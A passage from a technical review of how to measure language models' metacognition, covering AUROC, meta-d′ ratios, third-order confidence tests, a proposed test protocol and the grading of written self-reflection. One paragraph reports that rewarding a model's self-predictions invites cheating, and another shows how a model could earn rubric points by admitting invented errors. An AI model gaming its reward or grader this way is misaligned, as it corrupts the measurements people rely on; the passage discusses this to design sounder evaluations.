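Calculating a full AUROC doesn't require assuming bell curves. The tester treats each rating on the scale in turn as the threshold for "high", plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate each time, and measures the area under the curve. With only two ratings there is only one threshold, and AUROC depends partly on where it lies. The ideal observer above would score 0.80 on a very fine scale, but 0.70 with only the lenient threshold and 0.66 with only the strict one. A scale with more than two ratings would have been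 better for models A and B.

### Meta-d′ and the ratio to d′

Even a full AUROC depends on how well the subject does the task. In a two-choice task, some right answers are lucky guesses, and nobody can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Harder tasks produce more guesses. An ideal observer that gets 69 percent right has an AUROC of about 0.66, while one that gets 84 percent right has an AUROC of 0.80, although both judge their answers as well as their evidence permits.

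Meta-d′ is a way to allow for this. The tester first measures performance on the task itself. If the task is to say whether a sentence is positive or negative, the hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it calls positive. Then:

> d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A model with rates of 84 and 16 percent has a d′ of about 2.

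Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. A program estimates it by trying different values of meta-d′ and of the cut-offs between ratings. For each combination, it calculates how often an ideal observer would give each rating to right and to wrong answers. It adjusts the values until the model's actual ratings are as probable as possible, while keeping any preference for one of the two answers, measured relative to d′, the same as the model's.

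Because meta-d′ and d′ have the same units, the tester can divide one by the other:

> Metacognitive efficiency = meta-d′ ÷ d′

A ratio of 1 means the ratings are as informative as an ideal observer's. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30 percent of the evidence used for the answer is lost by the time the subject rates its confidence. The ratio can exceed 1 if the subject gets more information after answering, which could happen when a model reasons again while rating its answer.

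### Three models on three two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, measured meta-d′ in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 in the same prompt. The sentiment task had 20,000 trials per model and the other two had 10,000 each, with every trial in a new conversation.

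| Task | Model | d′ | Meta-d′ | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
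| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine ratios are below 1, but the ratings still reflected most of the evidence behind the answers. GPT-5's ratio barely changed between tasks, while its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.87, rising and falling with its d′. Its AUROC was lower for speech and writing mainly because it was worse at the task, though someone who looked only at AUROC might conclude that it was worse at judging its answers.

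AUROC and the ratio can rank results differently. DeepSeek on the sentiment task has a higher AUROC than Mistral on the speech-or-writing task (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower ratio (0.69 against 0.77). When the models did the same task, the two measures mostly agreed. GPT-5 used reasoning and DeepSeek did not, so the gap between them may reflect that setting as much as the models.

A model can have a fairly high ratio and still give ratings that are of little use. Mistral's ratio for the missing "the" is 0.69, but its AUROC is 0.55, barely above chance, so the ratings would hardly help anyone find its mistakes. This is probably partly because the models used the full five-point scale only for sentiment. If most answers get the same rating, most pairs are ties, and ties pull AUROC towards 0.5. Meta-d′ allows for badly placed cut-offs, but they still make the ratings less useful to a reader.

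The same researchers also tested whether the models became more cautious when a mistake would be costly. They added a warning to the prompt that one of the two answers carried a high risk, and measured the shift in the decision criterion:

> c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A criterion of 0 means no preference between the answers, and values further from 0 mean a stronger preference for one. GPT-5 shifted away from the risky answer in every task. On speech or writing, its criterion was −0.13 without a warning, −1.21 with a warning about one answer and 1.00 with a warning about the other. DeepSeek and Mistral usually shifted the same way, but often by much less. On sentiment, DeepSeek's criterion only moved from 0.21 without a warning to 0.14 with one warning and 0.31 with the other.

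If a model avoided the risky answer by switching answers at random, without using its uncertainty, d′ would fall, because the model would also give up answers for which it had strong evidence. In 19 of 27 comparisons between prompts, d′ did not differ significantly, which suggests that the models mostly changed their borderline answers. The result is less clear for GPT-5 on the missing "the", where d′ differed by 41 percent between two of the prompts. Dividing c by d′ to allow for this still gave the same pattern of shifts.

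### How far the measures depend on accuracy and bias

The ratio is supposed to be independent of how hard the task is and how readily the subject reports high confidence. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on six datasets from people doing two-choice perception tasks. As a first check, Rahnev altered a few of the ratings by lowering confidence in right answers and raising it in wrong ones. All 17 measures fell, as they should. Altering 6 percent of the trials in one dataset reduced average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.72.

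Rahnev then compared scores for easy and hard versions of each task, and for the same ratings recoded to be higher or lower overall. The table gives the change in each measure as an effect size, the difference divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. An ideal measure would have 0 in both columns.

| Measure | Effect of an easier task | Effect of higher confidence |
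|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| Meta-d′ | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| Meta-d′ ÷ d′ | −0.18 | 0.27 |
| Meta-d′ − d′ | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| AUROC ÷ an ideal observer's AUROC | −0.39 | 0.09 |
| Meta-noise | −0.29 | −0.21 |

Dividing by d′ removes most of the dependence on the task, but subtracting d′ overcorrects, so people seem to judge their own answers less accurately when the task gets easier. Meta-noise comes from a model of how random error enters a confidence rating. It is harder to compute, but higher confidence shifts it in the opposite direction from the ratio, so a difference that appears on both measures is unlikely to be due to confidence bias. A preference for one of the two answers had little effect on any measure, though only ten people took part in that test.

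Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, had already analysed data from 6,912 people and found that no current measure was independent of task performance. Rahnev agrees that none is perfect but still recommends the ratio as the default, because no alternative was clearly better on every test.

Some of Rahnev's practical advice should carry over to language models. The ratio becomes unstable when d′ is close to 0, so the task should be easy enough to keep d′ above 1, which corresponds to about 69 percent correct. Mixing easy and hard questions can inflate the score. When Rahnev calculated scores separately from odd and even trials, the two sets correlated at only 0.42 on average with 50 trials but at 0.86 with 100. Rahnev also warns against assuming that a ratio below 1 means lost evidence, because the ratio is also low when a subject's cut-offs for "high" and "low" shift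 from trial to trial.

All these data come from people looking at simple displays. A tester can give a model 10,000 questions, as Servajean and Servajean did. Asking that many makes random error small, but it doesn't remove any dependence the score has on accuracy or bias.

### What to do with open questions

A model could give hundreds of different answers to "In what year did Spain and Portugal sign the Treaty of Tordesillas?" Because it isn't choosing between two options, its answers have no hit rate or false-alarm rate, so we can't calculate a d′ to divide by.

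Some researchers avoid this problem by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two options and the confidence rating as the choice between them. Cacioli explains that this fails because d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does. An earlier version of the same paper used such ratios. Cacioli later found that their order closely matched that of the slopes described above (rank correlation 0.95), which means they reflected the widths of the distributions and not the models' efficiency. Servajean and Servajean also note that relabelling the answers this way is possible but may break the assumptions behind meta-d′.

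Another solution is to change the questions. Wang, Wu and colleagues designed the DMC method to separate metacognitive ability from task ability (*Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*). The method starts with multiple-choice questions and pairs the correct option with each wrong one, in both orders so that a preference for the first option cancels out. A four-option question becomes six two-option questions. The model answers them and gives its confidence, which the researchers sort into a few levels.

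The rest of the method is close to the meta-d′ ratio. The researchers calculate d′ from the answers, then find the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence levels. To find it, they minimise the squared differences between predicted and observed shares, and require accuracy to rise with each level of confidence. The score is the required d′ divided by the d′ calculated from the answers.

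They tried this on eight sets of questions, from school mathematics to medicine. Averaged over three methods of obtaining confidence, LLaMA2-70B scored 0.32, GPT-3.5 scored 0.48 and GPT-4 scored 0.55. The method mattered about as much as the model. GPT-4 scored 0.36 when the researchers asked it for a number, and 0.72 when they used the consistency of its answers over repeated samples as the measure of confidence.

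Wang and colleagues argue that DMC separates the two abilities because its scores hardly vary between sets of questions. The standard deviation of GPT-3.5's DMC scores was less than 1 percent of their average, compared with 29 to 73 percent for AUROC. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a formula that always produced the same number would be even more stable, and a real model's efficiency may well differ between subjects, as Mistral's did between tasks. The AUROC figures are also odd, because eight scores between 0.5 and 1 can't have a standard deviation of more than about 38 percent of their average. Some of the scores must therefore have been far below chance, unless the researchers calculated them in an unusual way.

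Turning an open question into a choice also changes what it tests. A model that can't recall the year of the treaty may still recognise 1494 when the alternative is 1520. To keep the questions open, a tester can use a measure that Cacioli adapts from information theory:

> Normalised information = I(correctness; confidence) ÷ H(correctness)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before the model's confidence is known, and I is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. For the invented models, confidence removes 12 percent of the uncertainty for A and just under 4 percent for B. Small samples inflate the figure, so Cacioli shuffles the confidence ratings many times, calculates the score that chance alone would produce, and subtracts it. The measure adjusts for the share of answers that are right, but it doesn't compare the model with an ideal observer, so it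 can't show how much better the model could have done.

Among the four models Cacioli tested, normalised information ranged from 0.15 to 0.30 on one set of trivia questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 58.4 percent of all questions right, but 82.8 percent of the half it was most confident about. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct got more right overall, 62.7 percent, but only 80.1 percent of its most confident half, because its confidence was less informative. The four models ranked in the same order by AUROC as by normalised information, so AUROC, the simpler measure, would have been enough to rank them.

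Marking errors can invalidate any of these scores. Cacioli's original marking program often failed to recognise a correct answer inside a longer sentence, and it missed 53 percent of one model's correct answers. With an improved program, Mistral's measured accuracy rose by 13 points, and the model fell from first to third in normalised information. An earlier finding that less accurate models had more informative confidence no longer held after the correction.

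### Which measure to use

| What the tester wants to know | Measure | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Whether users can take the stated percentages at face value | ECE, with accuracy at each level of confidence | It can be near zero when sensitivity is zero, and small samples inflate it |
| How good the probabilities are overall | Brier score, split into its three parts | The total depends heavily on accuracy |
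| Whether confidence helps to find errors | AUROC, with the type-2 hit and false-alarm rates | There must be enough errors, and the scale needs more than two ratings |
| Whether a yes/no self-assessment carries information | Type-2 hit and false-alarm rates, with type-2 d′ as a summary | Type-2 d′ can change when the model says "yes" more readily |
| Which model uses its evidence better on a two-choice task | Meta-d′ ÷ d′, with AUROC beside it | d′ should be above 1 and all questions about equally hard |
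| Which model's confidence is more informative on open questions | Normalised information or AUROC | Marking errors can reverse the order, and so can differences in how hard the errors are to spot |
| Whether a model becomes more cautious when mistakes are costly | Shift in the criterion c | If d′ changes too, the shift is harder to interpret |

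## Testing and scoring third-order judgements

To score a judgement about confidence, a tester needs a rule for deciding when that confidence was right. Most of the methods come from experiments in which psychologists tested such rules on people. Those experiments also give a reason to distrust an impressive result.

### Choosing between two confidence ratings

Recht and colleagues showed 12 experienced observers, three of whom were co-authors, two striped patches at a time. The observers said which patch had the wider stripes, then rated their confidence in that answer as high or low. After every second trial, they made a third-order judgement by choosing which of their last two confidence ratings better reflected how they had done. They then made a fourth-order judgement by rating their confidence in that choice as high or low. Each observer completed 800 trials, or 400 pairs, in about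 an hour, and on average they got 78 percent of the first-order answers right.

Asking observers to choose the better of two confidence ratings, rather than judge one rating alone, makes even someone who would claim to be sure of every rating reject half of them. But observers could misread the task and pick the answer they feel surer about, so the researchers explained it with an example. Suppose an observer guesses on one trial and reports low confidence, then feels slightly surer than usual on the next and reports high confidence. The low rating is the better one, because it was clearly appropriate and the high rating was borderline. The observers seem to have understood, because they preferred a low rating to a high one on 34 percent of trials on average. They would never have done that if they were picking the surer answer.

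The score for each order comes from the score for the order below:

> Second-order score = d′ with high confidence − d′ with low confidence
>
> Third-order score = second-order score for chosen ratings − second-order score for declined ratings
>
> Fourth-order score = third-order score when sure of the choice − third-order score when unsure

Suppose that d′ for the chosen ratings is 2.0 when confidence is high and 0.6 when it is low, a difference of 1.4. For the declined ratings, d′ is 1.3 and 0.9, a difference of 0.4. The third-order score is 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.0, which means that confidence predicted accuracy much better for the chosen ratings than for the declined ones.

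These scores also depend on how well a person sees the stripes, so the researchers divided each one by the score of an ideal observer with the same eyesight. The ideal observer gets a noisy sample of evidence from each patch and picks the patch with the larger sample. It reports high confidence if the gap between the two samples exceeds a cut-off. At the third order, it chooses the trial whose gap is further from the cut-off, in either direction. If the cut-off is 1.0 and the gaps are 0.1 and 1.2, the distances are 0.9 and 0.2, so it chooses the first trial, where its confidence was low. At the fourth order, it is sure of this choice if the two distances differ enough. A score of 1 after this division means a person did as well as their eyesight allowed, and 0 means the judgements carried no information.

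Most observers came close to the ideal at the second order. They fell further behind at the third and fourth, but stayed above chance. A few did better at the third or fourth order, relative to the ideal, than at a lower order. This is odd if each judgement starts from the degraded evidence left by the previous one, because later judgements can't recover lost information.

The researchers' explanation distinguishes two kinds of noise. "Perception-like" noise damages the evidence and carries over to every later judgement. "Decision-like" noise, perhaps from a lapse of attention or an unsteady cut-off, affects only the current reply. The main experiment barely favours this account. After a correction for chance differences, the account had a 0.38 probability of being the best of three candidate models, against 0.33 and 0.29 for the others.

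A follow-up gives better evidence that noise depends on the type of reply rather than the order. Ten of the observers returned and made the forced choice at the second order and the high-or-low rating at the third, and the noise the researchers had measured for each type of reply stayed with that type. So if a tester uses a rating at one order and a forced choice at the next, some of the difference in scores may come from the format.

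Each extra order is also harder to detect, because even an ideal observer's scores move towards chance as it divides the same evidence more finely. Recht and colleagues calculate that distinguishing an ideal observer from a random one as precisely at the fifth order as at the third would take up to 8,000 trials. Completing that many would take a person at least ten hours. Even at the fourth order, 800 trials are enough only if d′ is between 1 and 1.5, because people who see the stripes poorly have little evidence to reassess and those who see them very well make too few mistakes.

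### A finer confidence scale under another name

Zheng and colleagues asked whether people need a separate ability to judge their own confidence. They showed 36 people two squares, one with 100 dots and one with 85, and had them decide which contained more. In one set of 400 trials, each person then reported high or low confidence. If they reported high confidence, they said whether they were absolutely confident or just had a strong feeling; if low, they said whether they had no idea or at least an inkling. The researchers counted "absolutely confident" and "no idea" as high certainty about the confidence rating.

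Metacognitive efficiency (meta-d′ divided by d′) was 0.96 when people reported high certainty in their confidence and 0.46 when they reported low certainty. Their confidence was much more informative when they said they were sure of it, which looks like good third-order judgement.

In another 400 trials, the same people rated their confidence once, from 1 to 4. The researchers then translated these ratings as if they were pairs of replies:

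| Four-point rating | Confidence | Certainty about the confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | high |
| 2 | low | low |
| 3 | high | low |
| 4 | high | high |

The translated ratings gave efficiencies of 0.98 and 0.45, almost the same as before, although they involved no third-order judgements. Any sensible use of a four-point scale would produce this result, because answers rated 4 and 1 differ more in accuracy than answers rated 3 and 2, which makes confidence look more informative at the ends of the scale.

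Zheng and colleagues conclude that one system probably makes both judgements. They considered the objection that people had mentally merged the two replies into a four-point scale. If so, the match should have been closer for those who had already used the scale, and it wasn't. But the wording could have caused the match whatever the order of the tasks, because someone who chooses between "absolutely confident" and "a strong feeling" is still describing their confidence in the answer.

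Sherman and Seth (2024), in *Knowing that you know that you know?*, make the same criticism. They also ran their own experiment, which used the same kind of forced choice as Recht and colleagues' but was designed independently. Participants treated judging which side of a screen had more dots as an exam, and predicted a grade from A to D. After each pair of exams, they chose the one whose prediction better matched the result. Thirty people completed 250 pairs each. Sherman and Seth had planned to exclude anyone whose accuracy was outside 60 to 80 percent, but they relaxed these limits because the original ones would have removed more than half the participants.

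The result partly replicates the earlier one. AUROC was 0.04 higher for the chosen exams than for the others, but efficiency was no higher. Sherman and Seth suspected that people were simply choosing whichever grade was more extreme, because someone who predicts an A or a D is usually surer than someone who predicts a B or a C. When they kept only the pairs with two middling grades, where this shortcut can't work, the advantage in AUROC disappeared. They found largely the same pattern when they reanalysed the data from Recht and colleagues.

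One of their checks is less convincing. When both exams in a pair had the same predicted grade, the advantage in AUROC was no longer statistically significant. But it fell only from 0.04 to 0.03, and from 0.05 to 0.04 in the older data. With fewer pairs to analyse, the estimates were less precise, which may explain much of the change.

When people predicted the same grade for both exams, they still chose the better-matched exam 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They could have done this without third-order judgement. If both predictions were a B, the better match is the exam where the answer was right. To choose it, people only needed a faint sense of which answer they were surer of, too faint to change the grade.

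### When the third-order question becomes a second-order one

The same problem is worse for language models, because many of them hardly vary their confidence. With two levels of confidence, "high" is right if the answer is right, and "low" is right if the answer is wrong:

| Answer | Confidence | Was the confidence right? |
|---|---|---|
| right | high | yes |
| wrong | high | no |
| right | low | no |
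| wrong | low | yes |

If a model always says "high", only the top two rows occur, and its confidence is right exactly when its answer is right. If it gets 150 of 200 questions right, for example, its confidence is right in those 150 cases and no others. "Was your confidence right?" then always has the same correct reply as "Was your answer right?", so a high score on the third-order question shows nothing more than a high score on the second-order one.

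The same problem arises for a model that uses both high and low confidence ratings. When its confidence is high, "Is the answer right?" and "Was the confidence right?" have the same correct reply, and when its confidence is low, they have opposite ones. Knowing whether the answer is right therefore settles whether the confidence was. A third-order reply can only be useful if it contains information about the answer that the confidence rating left out.

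*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* sets out two possible sources of ordinary confidence. It could be a direct readout of the signal that produced the answer, or a separate computation that draws on partly independent signals. Only the separate computation would let a model notice a mistake after it had committed to an answer. The same two possibilities apply to third-order judgements. If a third-order reply is a readout of the signal behind the confidence rating, it can reflect how close the rating was to the cut-off, but not whether the signal itself was misleading.

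### Scoring model A's third-order replies

Model A, from the invented example in the previous section, had high confidence in 112 right answers and 24 wrong ones, and low confidence in 28 right answers and 36 wrong ones. Its second-order judgement was right in 112 + 36 = 148 cases and wrong in 24 + 28 = 52.

The tester now asks A whether it is sure of each judgement. It says "sure" for 111 of the 148 right judgements and 26 of the 52 wrong ones:

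> Type-3 hit rate = 111 ÷ 148 = 0.75
>
> Type-3 false-alarm rate = 26 ÷ 52 = 0.50
>
> AUROC = (1 + 0.75 − 0.50) ÷ 2 = 0.625

This AUROC comes from a single threshold between "sure" and "unsure". Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.70, so A does better than chance.

But a trivial program that printed "sure" after every "high" and "unsure" after every "low" would do better still, because A's high ratings are right 82 percent of the time and its low ratings only 56 percent. The program would have a hit rate of 112 ÷ 148 = 0.76 and a false-alarm rate of 24 ÷ 52 = 0.46. Its AUROC would be 0.65, without using the questions or the answers.

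To see whether A's replies add anything to its ratings, the tester has to look at high and low confidence separately. The left half of the table splits A's replies this way. The right half shows what might happen if A rated the same answers once, in new conversations, on a four-point scale.

| Two replies | Right answers | Wrong answers | Single rating | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
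| High, sure | 90 | 14 | 4 | 88 | 13 |
| High, unsure | 22 | 10 | 3 | 24 | 11 |
| Low, unsure | 16 | 15 | 2 | 15 | 16 |
| Low, sure | 12 | 21 | 1 | 13 | 20 |

Whether A is sure of its confidence helps predict whether its answer is right. When A's confidence was high, 87 percent of its answers were right if it was sure of that confidence, and 69 percent if it was unsure. Treating the four kinds of reply as four levels of confidence raises the ordinary AUROC for A's answers from 0.70 to 0.74.

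The four-point scale does nearly as well, however. If 4 and 1 count as "sure", A is sure of 88 + 20 = 108 of the 148 right judgements and 13 + 13 = 26 of the 52 wrong ones. This gives a third-order AUROC of 0.615, only 0.01 below the score from the separate question. With 200 answers, a gap that small is indistinguishable from noise. A's third-order score is above chance, but there is no sign of any ability beyond reporting confidence more finely. If the scale had given 0.50 and the gap had held up over many more questions, a finer scale would not have explained the gap.

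A verdict of "too high", "appropriate" or "too low" on a percentage needs different scoring. A single answer can't show that 90 percent was too high, so the tester has to compare answers with the same rating. Suppose A gives 90 percent confidence to 100 answers, then calls this too high for 30 and appropriate for 70. If 18 of the 30 are right (60 percent) and 63 of the 70 are right (90 percent), A has correctly identified the answers that deserved less confidence. If accuracy is 70 percent in both groups, "too high" was the correct verdict for all 100, and A's verdicts did not separate more accurate answers from less accurate ones.

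The model's verdicts on its own confidence ratings need a comparison too. The tester can ask for each rating again in a new conversation and, if the second rating is lower, count the first as "too high". If the second ratings sort the answers as well as the verdicts do, the verdicts were just more confidence ratings.

### The closest work on language models

Nobody appears to have published a direct third-order test of a language model that includes such a comparison. *AwarenessBench*, published in September 2026, has models answer 453 multiple-choice questions five times each and state their confidence, but it does not test third-order judgements.

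The closest work is the training study by Liu and colleagues from June 2026, which counts the confidence attached to a sentence as faithful if it is close to the model's consistency over repeated answers, here within 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate prompt, the model sees its answer and says, from 0 to 1, how confident it is that its expressed confidence matches its internal confidence. The researchers treat this number as a prediction of the share of faithful figures:

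> Actual faithfulness = sentences with a faithful confidence ÷ all sentences
>
> Prediction score = 1 − (predicted faithfulness − actual faithfulness)²

If three of four figures are faithful and the model predicts 0.95, its score is 1 − (0.95 − 0.75)² = 0.96. The scoring is generous, because a model that always predicts 0.5 can't score below 0.75 on any answer.

During training, the model writes 32 answers to each question. Answers with above-average faithfulness get extra weight, and more still if the model's prediction was accurate. The researchers tried this on four small open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The table shows average faithfulness over ten sets of questions for the two largest, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

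| Model | Before training | Trained without the predictions | Trained with the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

So a third-order signal helped these models make better second-order judgements, but this doesn't establish that they are good at third-order judgement. The reported average prediction score rose during training, but so did faithfulness. As a model's confidence becomes faithful for most answers, its score could rise even if it predicted 0.9 for every one. Ruling this out would require evidence that predictions were higher for faithful answers than for unfaithful ones, which the average score can't provide.

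Another of their results suggests that the judgements may partly restate the model's confidence in its answers. Before training, they had Llama rate how well the wording of each of its answers matched its internal confidence, and used the ratings to select training examples. Training on the highest-rated examples worked best for answers the model gave consistently, and training on the lowest-rated worked best for most answers it gave inconsistently. For answers with a consistency of 0.9 to 1, faithfulness was 0.91 after training on the highest-rated examples and 0.82 after training on the lowest-rated. For answers with a consistency of 0.2 to 0.3, it was 0.62 and 0.87 respectively. The most likely reason is that Llama gave higher ratings to answers it was more confident in, whether or not the wording matched that confidence.

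They also tried rewarding accurate predictions without rewarding faithfulness. With this reward, Llama's faithfulness reached only 0.71, and the share of questions it got right fell from 31 to 21 percent. They point out that directly rewarding predictions invites cheating, because a model can state its confidence badly, predict that it has done so, and be rewarded.

They also measured the faithfulness of leading commercial models, including GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70), but they report third-order predictions only from the small models they trained.

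### A protocol for the missing test

The test below checks whether a model's third-order replies contain more information than a finer confidence rating would. It uses open questions because even a blind guess is right half the time in a two-option task. A "low" confidence rating there would be correct at most half the time, so a model could score well just by being sure of every "high". With open questions, a doubtful answer can be very likely wrong, so a model can also have good reason to be sure of a "low".

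To keep the comparison fair, the prompts define "right" as meaning that the answer has at least a 50 percent chance of being correct, and "sure" as meaning that the judgement has at least an 80 percent chance of being correct. On the four-point scale, 1 therefore means that the answer is at most 20 percent likely to be right, 2 means above 20 but below 50 percent, 3 means at least 50 but below 80 percent, and 4 means 80 percent or above.

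The third-order prompt is:

> Question: In what year did Spain and Portugal sign the Treaty of Tordesillas?
>
> You gave this answer earlier: 1493
>
> You then judged that this answer was probably RIGHT.
>
> How likely is it that this judgement is correct? Reply SURE if the chance is at least 80 percent and UNSURE if it is lower. Reply with one line and nothing else:
>
> Certainty: [SURE or UNSURE]

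Every prompt goes into a new conversation, with search and other tools off and the same reasoning setting throughout.

1. Pilot the model on 200 questions. Have it answer each one and judge the answer "right" or "wrong". Change the difficulty until each judgement makes up at least a quarter of the total, then set these questions aside.
2. Have the model answer 2,000 new questions of the same kind, and mark the answers.
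3. Show it each answer and ask for a judgement, "right" or "wrong".
4. Show it each answer and judgement, and ask whether it is sure, as in the prompt above.
5. Show it each answer again, without the judgement, and ask for a rating on the four-point scale.
6. Repeat step 3 for every answer. If the two judgements agree, count this as "sure", and if they differ, count it as "unsure".
7. Repeat step 4 for 400 answers chosen at random, but reverse the judgement, so that "probably RIGHT" becomes "probably WRONG".
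8. Repeat step 4 four more times for 200 answers, with the judgement unchanged, to see how often the reply changes by chance.

This takes 11,200 calls after the pilot, nearly all of them with replies of a few words.

Step 6 is needed because the third-order question shows the model its answer again, and the model may spot a mistake by rereading the answer without assessing its earlier judgement. Step 7 checks whether the model is responding to the judgement. If it gives the same replies whichever judgement it sees, an AUROC of 0.625 on the original judgements will become 0.375 on the reversed ones. A model that passes this check has understood the question, but it may still be judging the answer again and comparing the result with the judgement in the prompt.

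The tester scores steps 4, 5 and 6 against the judgements from step 3, and calculates a third-order AUROC for each. In step 5, a rating of 4 counts as "sure" only if the model had judged the answer "right" in step 3, and a rating of 1 only if it had judged the answer "wrong". Otherwise, these ratings count as "unsure". The tester should also calculate the score of the trivial rule that labels every "right" judgement "sure" and every "wrong" judgement "unsure".

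The number of questions determines how small a gap the test can find. These figures assume hit and false-alarm rates like model A's, and treat the two scores as independent:

| Questions | Smallest gap in AUROC that the test would detect 80 percent of the time |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.15 |
| 800 | 0.08 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 |
| 8,000 | 0.02 |

A test with 800 trials, which was enough for Recht and colleagues, would miss most gaps below 0.08. A gap smaller than 0.05 would have little practical value, so 2,000 questions is a reasonable minimum. Because all the scores come from the same answers, the real test may be somewhat more sensitive than the table suggests. The tester should decide in advance how large a gap would count, and calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole questions.

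| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Step 4 scores no higher than the trivial rule | There is no sign that the replies add to the original judgement, though scores within "right" and within "wrong" are worth checking |
| Step 4 beats the rule but not the four-point scale | The third-order reply is a finer confidence rating |
| Step 4 beats the scale but not the repeated judgement | The gain may come from a second look at the answer |
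| Step 4 beats all three, and the replies follow the reversed judgements | The third-order question brings out information that the other prompts miss |

Even the last result would not show where the information comes from. A different model given the same question, answer and judgement might identify which judgements to trust just as well.

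## Grading written self-reflection

Many people test self-reflection by asking a model to reflect on its answer in prose, then to reflect on that reflection. They grade the text for depth instead of using confidence ratings. The grade can depend more on how well the text is written than on whether it is right.

Suppose a model has answered that Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas in 1493, with 90 percent confidence, and the tester asks it to reflect on both. One invented reply is eloquent:

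> A familiar date can easily feel like knowledge. I may have been confident because the year came to mind easily, rather than because of the evidence for it. But I should question this doubt too, since humility can also become a habit.

Another is plain:

> The pope's ruling on these lands dates from 1493. The treaty came after it, in 1494. 90 percent was too high.

In the eloquent reply, the model doubts its answer and then doubts that doubt, so a grader looking for layers of reflection will find two. But the same reply would fit any answer. The tester can check the dates in the plain reply against a history book, and can check "too high" against the other answers the model gave with 90 percent confidence.

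### Rubrics, graders and agreement

A rubric lists the criteria for each score. A rubric for depth might give 1 point for expressing doubt, 2 for giving a reason for it and 3 for questioning the reflection itself. The eloquent reply would get 3 and the plain one at most 2, even though only the plain one corrects the mistake.

Graders can be people or language models. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) used both to grade trick questions that models had written. Three grader models checked whether each item was new, clear and simple enough, and whether it had a tempting wrong answer and a single right one. An item failed if any grader failed it on any criterion. Under this strict rule, if each grader wrongly rejected 10 percent of good items, independently of the others, the three together would reject about 27 percent of them.

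Two graduate students also marked a fifth of the items. The usual measure of agreement between graders is kappa, which allows for the agreement they would reach by chance:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each call 90 of 100 reflections "deep" and agree on 84. By chance alone they would agree on 82 percent, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.02 ÷ 0.18 = 0.11, close to no agreement beyond chance. If each had called 50 reflections "deep", the same 84 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

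The two students had a kappa of 0.55 before they discussed their disagreements, and the grader models had a kappa of 0.54 with the human labels. Both figures are moderate, even though most of the criteria were fairly concrete. Grading for "depth" depends more on the grader's taste. High agreement would not prove that the grades are right, because graders can agree by sharing a bias, such as a preference for polished prose.

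### Length, style and the grader's preferences

If a rubric gives points for each doubt or reason, a longer reply has more chances to score. To measure the effect of length, a tester can add the same generic paragraph to a sample of replies and grade them again. To measure the effect of style, the tester can have someone rewrite each reply in plain sentences that make the same claims, so that any change in the average score comes from the writing.

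Some rubrics reward the outward signs of reflection. *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping for Large Language Models* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sketches a formula for rewarding reflection but never uses it to calculate a score. The formula gives 0.3 for admitting an error, 0.3 for changing strategy and up to 0.4 for consulting varied sources. A model could earn 0.6 by admitting to an invented error and then changing strategy. The full formula also rewards correct answers, but many depth rubrics don't.

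Grader models may also prefer text that resembles their own. Weatherhead and colleagues used three graders that were also among the eight models they tested. Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues (2026) took more care in *MEDLEY-BENCH*, a benchmark of how models revise their beliefs. They used the median score from three graders of different model families, and no grader marked a model from its own family. The graders could still share a preference, and Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may favour the way language models write.

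The graders scored ten qualities, such as whether a model admitted flaws in its reasoning and whether it restated opposing views fairly. A single factor explained 80 percent of the variation between models on these scores. Models that are good at one kind of reflection may be good at all of them, or the graders may have responded mainly to fluent writing. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, the score for articulation, which comes largely from the graders, rose from 66.8 to 70.6. The score for updating confidence sensibly, which a program calculates without any grader, fell from 57.2 to 53.7.

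### When the second attempt repeats the mistake

Another way to judge a reflection is to check whether the model's next answer is better. Weatherhead and colleagues asked eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, to write items for the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the test's best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the test-taker has to find the price of the ball. The right answer is five cents, though ten cents comes to mind first.

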